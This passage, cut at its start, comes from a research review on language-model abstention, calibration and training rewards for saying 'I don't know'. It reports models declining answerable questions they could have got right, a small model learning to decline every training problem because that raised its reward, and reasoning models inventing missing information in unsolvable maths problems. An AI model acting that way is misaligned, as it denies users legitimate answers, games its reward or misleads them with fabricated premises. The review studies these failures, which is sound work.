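Confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, so a rise of one standard deviation cut the odds of abstaining by about 63%. The question's difficulty, wording and topic, and the amount of relevant text a search could find, had standardised effects about a tenth as large.

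GPT-4o's abstentions depended on its confidence but were not well targeted. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% in the first phase to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If it had answered every question and got as many right as in the first phase, about 337 of its answers to the 566 declined questions (60%) would have been right.

The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between cases where it strongly preferred an answer over declining and cases where the preference was weak. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of them without any push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attribute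 about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

This is good evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but the signal may not be only doubt about the answer. The researchers selected the contrasting cases partly by how much probability the model gave to declining, so the push may also have acted directly on the choice to decline. The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. At one extreme of the push, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right, and at the other it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If the push only added answers to those Gemma was already giving, about 51% of the added answers were right, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

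In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the model's confidence had similar effects on abstention (1.03 and 1.09). But it applied the instruction far too cautiously. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 98

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would have switched at 80%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that worked. A gap is hard to see when a model answers or declines nearly everything, so instructions like these could help an order test by moving the model away from those extremes.

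### Confidence that predicts the decision better than the truth

A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), tested what stated confidence measures. Models answered a question and stated their confidence. They were told only afterwards that they could either show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

Across four models and two sets of questions, Kumaran found that the confidence a model stated on a ten-step verbal scale predicted whether it would withdraw its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran calculated how often a kept answer had higher confidence than a withdrawn one, and how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. Chance is 50% for both, and the first figure was 5 to 26 percentage points higher than the second. Confidence taken from the model's internal probabilities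 mostly did not predict abstention better than correctness. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with those probabilities, the remainder still predicted abstention but barely predicted correctness.

Stated confidence and abstention can therefore agree because something other than the chance of being right affects both. If an order test finds the same gap in both, the second result adds little to the first. Still, in all eight combinations, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

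### The effect of an "Unknown" option

Models also abstain because of how a question is presented. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on logic puzzles with a list of facts and a conclusion to mark true or false. With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" had little effect on questions that already had four options.

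Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" barely changed how often the models chose that option; the difference was at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

When the researchers removed the option and asked the abandoned questions again, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer. But guessing would get half of these questions right. If the models could solve a share k and guessed on the rest,

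0.66 = k + (1 − k) × 0.5

which gives k = 0.32. They may therefore have been in real doubt about two thirds of the questions on which they abstained. Without the option, they got about 79% of all the puzzles right, so they also tended to abstain on the ones they found harder.

"Unknown" can also mean that the puzzle's facts don't settle the conclusion. A model that fails to find a long proof may wrongly conclude that none exists. This would explain why the models, when asked, attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question rather than to their own ability. Ling and colleagues found that the effect emerged with instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and was much weaker in the larger of the models they compared.

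The two questions in a matched pair should therefore offer the same kind of options. If a researcher asked "Will she win?" about the next election, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown", but asked "Who won?" about the last one, with four names and "unknown", the difference in format alone could make a model abstain more often on the question about the next election.

A simple instruction can have an even larger effect. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models about mostly obscure facts and told them to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%. The researchers then made the models guess at the questions they had declined. The guesses showed that GPT-5 mini had withheld 88% of its wrong answers, but also 53% of its right ones.

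GPT-5 mini was better at choosing when to abstain if the prompt included a request for its confidence, principles such as truthfulness, and a scoring rule of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. A model with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above 0.7. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. It was still overconfident, because only about 65% of the answers it gave were right.

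### Humility copied from Classical Chinese

The models in these experiments abstained too often or too rarely, but their abstentions were still somewhat related to their chance of being right. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* describes a small model that instead expressed doubt more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3% of replies) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). The researchers trained it only on Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early 20th century, and gave it no further training in how to answer questions.

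The researchers trace this to a convention in the training texts. An official often begins a reply with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed, confident answer. The model repeated the formula when a question resembled those in its training texts. For unfamiliar questions, it had no formula to copy, so it invented an answer without hedging.

The model's internal probabilities distinguished real history from fiction. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. It was 2.4 times as high for invented events as for real ones, and 4.2 times as high when a real event included an invented detail. In one example of the latter, the writer Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he really did, but also presents the art of flying, which is invented. As training continued, the difference in perplexity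 grew, but the model did not hedge more on unfamiliar questions.

The two hedging rates are averages over seven snapshots of a single training run, so the researchers treat the reversal as suggestive. It still illustrates how a model that copies writers' hedging can fail to hedge more where it knows less. An order test would detect this failure here, because this model hedges more where it knows more, but it could miss the copying in a model that learned its hedging from modern writers.

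### Recognising a problem and solving it anyway

Reasoning models can also fail to abstain even after writing down a good reason to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* gave five models maths problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem had no solution. The models abstained on 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In other cases they invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit. When one problem used an undefined symbol for an operation, a model wrote that the problem might lack information, then kept looking for a rule the operation might follow.

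The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it could correctly abstain at one of these points. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most of these classifiers could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy.

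Neither result proves that a model had concluded a problem was unsolvable. Repeated interruptions give it many chances to say "I don't know", and a classifier may only be detecting doubts that the model has already written down. Still, when the researchers monitored the internal signal and stepped in to encourage abstention, the weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61% and the strongest's from 54% to 78%. Their accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

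A model's confidence in its answer may not reflect whether the question can be answered. Wagner tested five small open models on questions with and without answers. Confidence separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones with a score of 64% to 84%, where 50% is chance. It separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with a score of only 54% to 67%, because the models were about as unsure of their replies to unanswerable questions as they were of their wrong answers.

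Classifiers trained on internal activity scored 97% to 99% on answerability, but much of that accuracy came from differences in wording. On the Reddit questions, where wording was less of a clue, they scored 69% to 73%, while confidence scored 50% to 58%. Telling the models to check a question's assumptions did not solve the problem, because they also challenged sound assumptions. When Wagner gave that instruction only for questions the classifier had flagged, the share of challenges that were justified tripled.

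Confidence did so badly on the first set partly because the models were inaccurate. They answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so their confidence was low on most of those questions too. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes that look like replies to unanswerable questions.

If a model abstained based only on its confidence in its answers, its result on an order test would depend on how hard the past questions were. It would abstain more on questions about next year's election than on questions about last year's, but it might abstain equally often on questions about next year's election and an obscure mayor from 1950. That wouldn't be dishonest, since the model can't answer either kind of question.

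### Rewarding a model for declining

Training can also discourage models from expressing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs of texts in which one had been preferred to the other, the kind of data developers use to train models on human preferences. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The difference is small, but a reward model, a program that learns from such choices to score replies, gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. The test questions all asked for capital cities, so the result may not hold for questions that deserve a hedge. If the penalty is general, it suppresses doubt about both the past and the future, as a benchmark that counts only right answers does.

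Developers can counter this by rewarding a model for declining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and declining scores c. As in Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, the model should then answer only when its probability p of being right is above a threshold, which here is c.

The table shows what a model should do if it is 90% sure who won the last election and 55% sure who will win the next one.

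| Reward for declining (c) | Last election | Next election |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answers | Answers |
| 0.4 | Answers | Answers |
| 0.7 | Answers | Abstains |
| 0.95 | Abstains | Abstains |

The model's levels of uncertainty are the same in every row, but the differences between them show up in its abstentions only when the reward is between 0.55 and 0.9.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with this reward and found that ordinary methods can teach a model to decline everything. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems early in training and c is 0.4. It can double its average reward by declining every problem. As it learns to do this, it attempts fewer problems and has few successes to learn from. With c at 0.4, a model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up declining every training problem.

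To prevent this, Arora and colleagues changed the quantity that training maximises to

(1 − c) × ln(chance of success) + c × ln(1 − chance of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to attempt problems. With this method, the same small model solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%.

The researchers also trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions for five levels of caution, each with its own value of c. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its error rate fell from 79.1% at the least cautious level, where declining earned nothing, to 8.9% at the most cautious, where declining earned 0.8. The share of problems it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

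Those figures also show that the model did not apply the threshold strictly. It could have solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the least cautious level, and so at most 17.8% at the most cautious. At most two thirds of its answers at the most cautious level were right, whereas a model that answered only when p was above 0.8 would have been right more than 80% of the time. The new formula partly explains this. If a model's attempts at a problem succeed with probability p below c, and it can choose only how often to answer, the formula is highest when it answers a share (1 − c) / (1 − p) of the time. At c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, it would answer 40% of the time, whereas under a strict threshold it would never answer. The model should still abstain more on harder problems, and an order test relies on this.

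Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's abstention score rose from 0.47 when declining earned a reward of 0.2 to 0.68 when it earned 0.8. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of similar size scored 0.59. The score rises when a model makes needed abstentions and falls when it makes unnecessary ones. A general rise in caution could account for part of the improvement, because the benchmark contains many unanswerable questions.

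### Training on questions about time

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions whose answers depend on the date. The models had a document to consult and could reply "No Answer". One question was who the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but she was unmarried in those years.

Declining an unanswerable question earned one point. A correct answer to an answerable question earned up to two points, one for an exact match and up to one for overlap in wording. Declining an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one earned nothing, apart from a small bonus for using the right format. This reward requires someone to label the unanswerable questions in advance, whereas Arora and colleagues' reward depends only on whether the model's answer is right.

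The share of unanswerable questions in the training data turned out to be critical. At 12.4%, the model largely ignored the option to abstain. At 50%, it always abstained. The rewards help to explain both results. Suppose a share u of the questions is unanswerable, and a model that can't tell which ones they are gets a share r of the others exactly right. Ignoring partial credit,

average reward for always declining = u

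average reward for always answering = 2(1 − u)r

Always answering is better if r is above about 7% when u = 0.124, but only if r is above 50% when u = 0.5. A change in the mix of questions can therefore move a model from one extreme to the other, even if its ability to recognise unanswerable questions stays the same.

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that gave exactly the right reply to 43% of the easier questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. Training with rewards also made the model better at declining unanswerable questions in that set than training on examples alone did, but it made the model guess more on the harder set.

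The skill did not carry over to other subjects. Before any of this training, the model correctly declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in a general reading test. After training with rewards on the easier time questions, it declined only 11. The number of answerable questions it declined also fell, from 1,047 to 4, so it had almost stopped abstaining on that test. Aggarwal's trained model, however, did decline unknowable questions on subjects absent from its training, at least when it could reason first.

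### Causes that could imitate the human order

A model that copies human language could reproduce the human order for other minds as well as for time, because people often write that they can't speak for someone else. Copying is less likely to produce that order for places, because encyclopedias describe distant towns as plainly as nearby ones.

Training could produce the order by rewarding abstention on a particular kind of question. If every unanswerable question in the training data were about the future, a model could get the full reward for abstention by declining all questions about the future. A reward based only on right and wrong answers could teach the same habit. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining 0.5, a model whose forecasts are right 30% of the time scores higher by declining every forecast than by answering every one. Doubting forecasts in general would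 be sensible for such a model, but if it learned to decline them as a fixed rule, it would also decline to say when the next solar eclipse will occur, which can be predicted accurately.

If a general reward for caution, raters' dislike of hedging, or an instruction to say "I don't know" affected both sides of a pair equally, it would not make a model abstain more on the side where people know less. It could still hide or reveal a real difference in how uncertain the model is about the two.

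Researchers could test whether a model abstains because of doubt or a fixed rule by announcing different payoffs, as Zong and colleagues did, and recording which questions it stops answering first. Suppose a model is 98% sure of the date of a future eclipse, 60% sure who will win an election and 30% sure who was mayor of a small town in 1950. If it abstains because of doubt, then as the payoff for abstaining rises, it should stop answering the mayor question first, then the election question, then the eclipse question. A model that declines all questions about the future would decline the eclipse and election questions at every payoff, while still naming a mayor.
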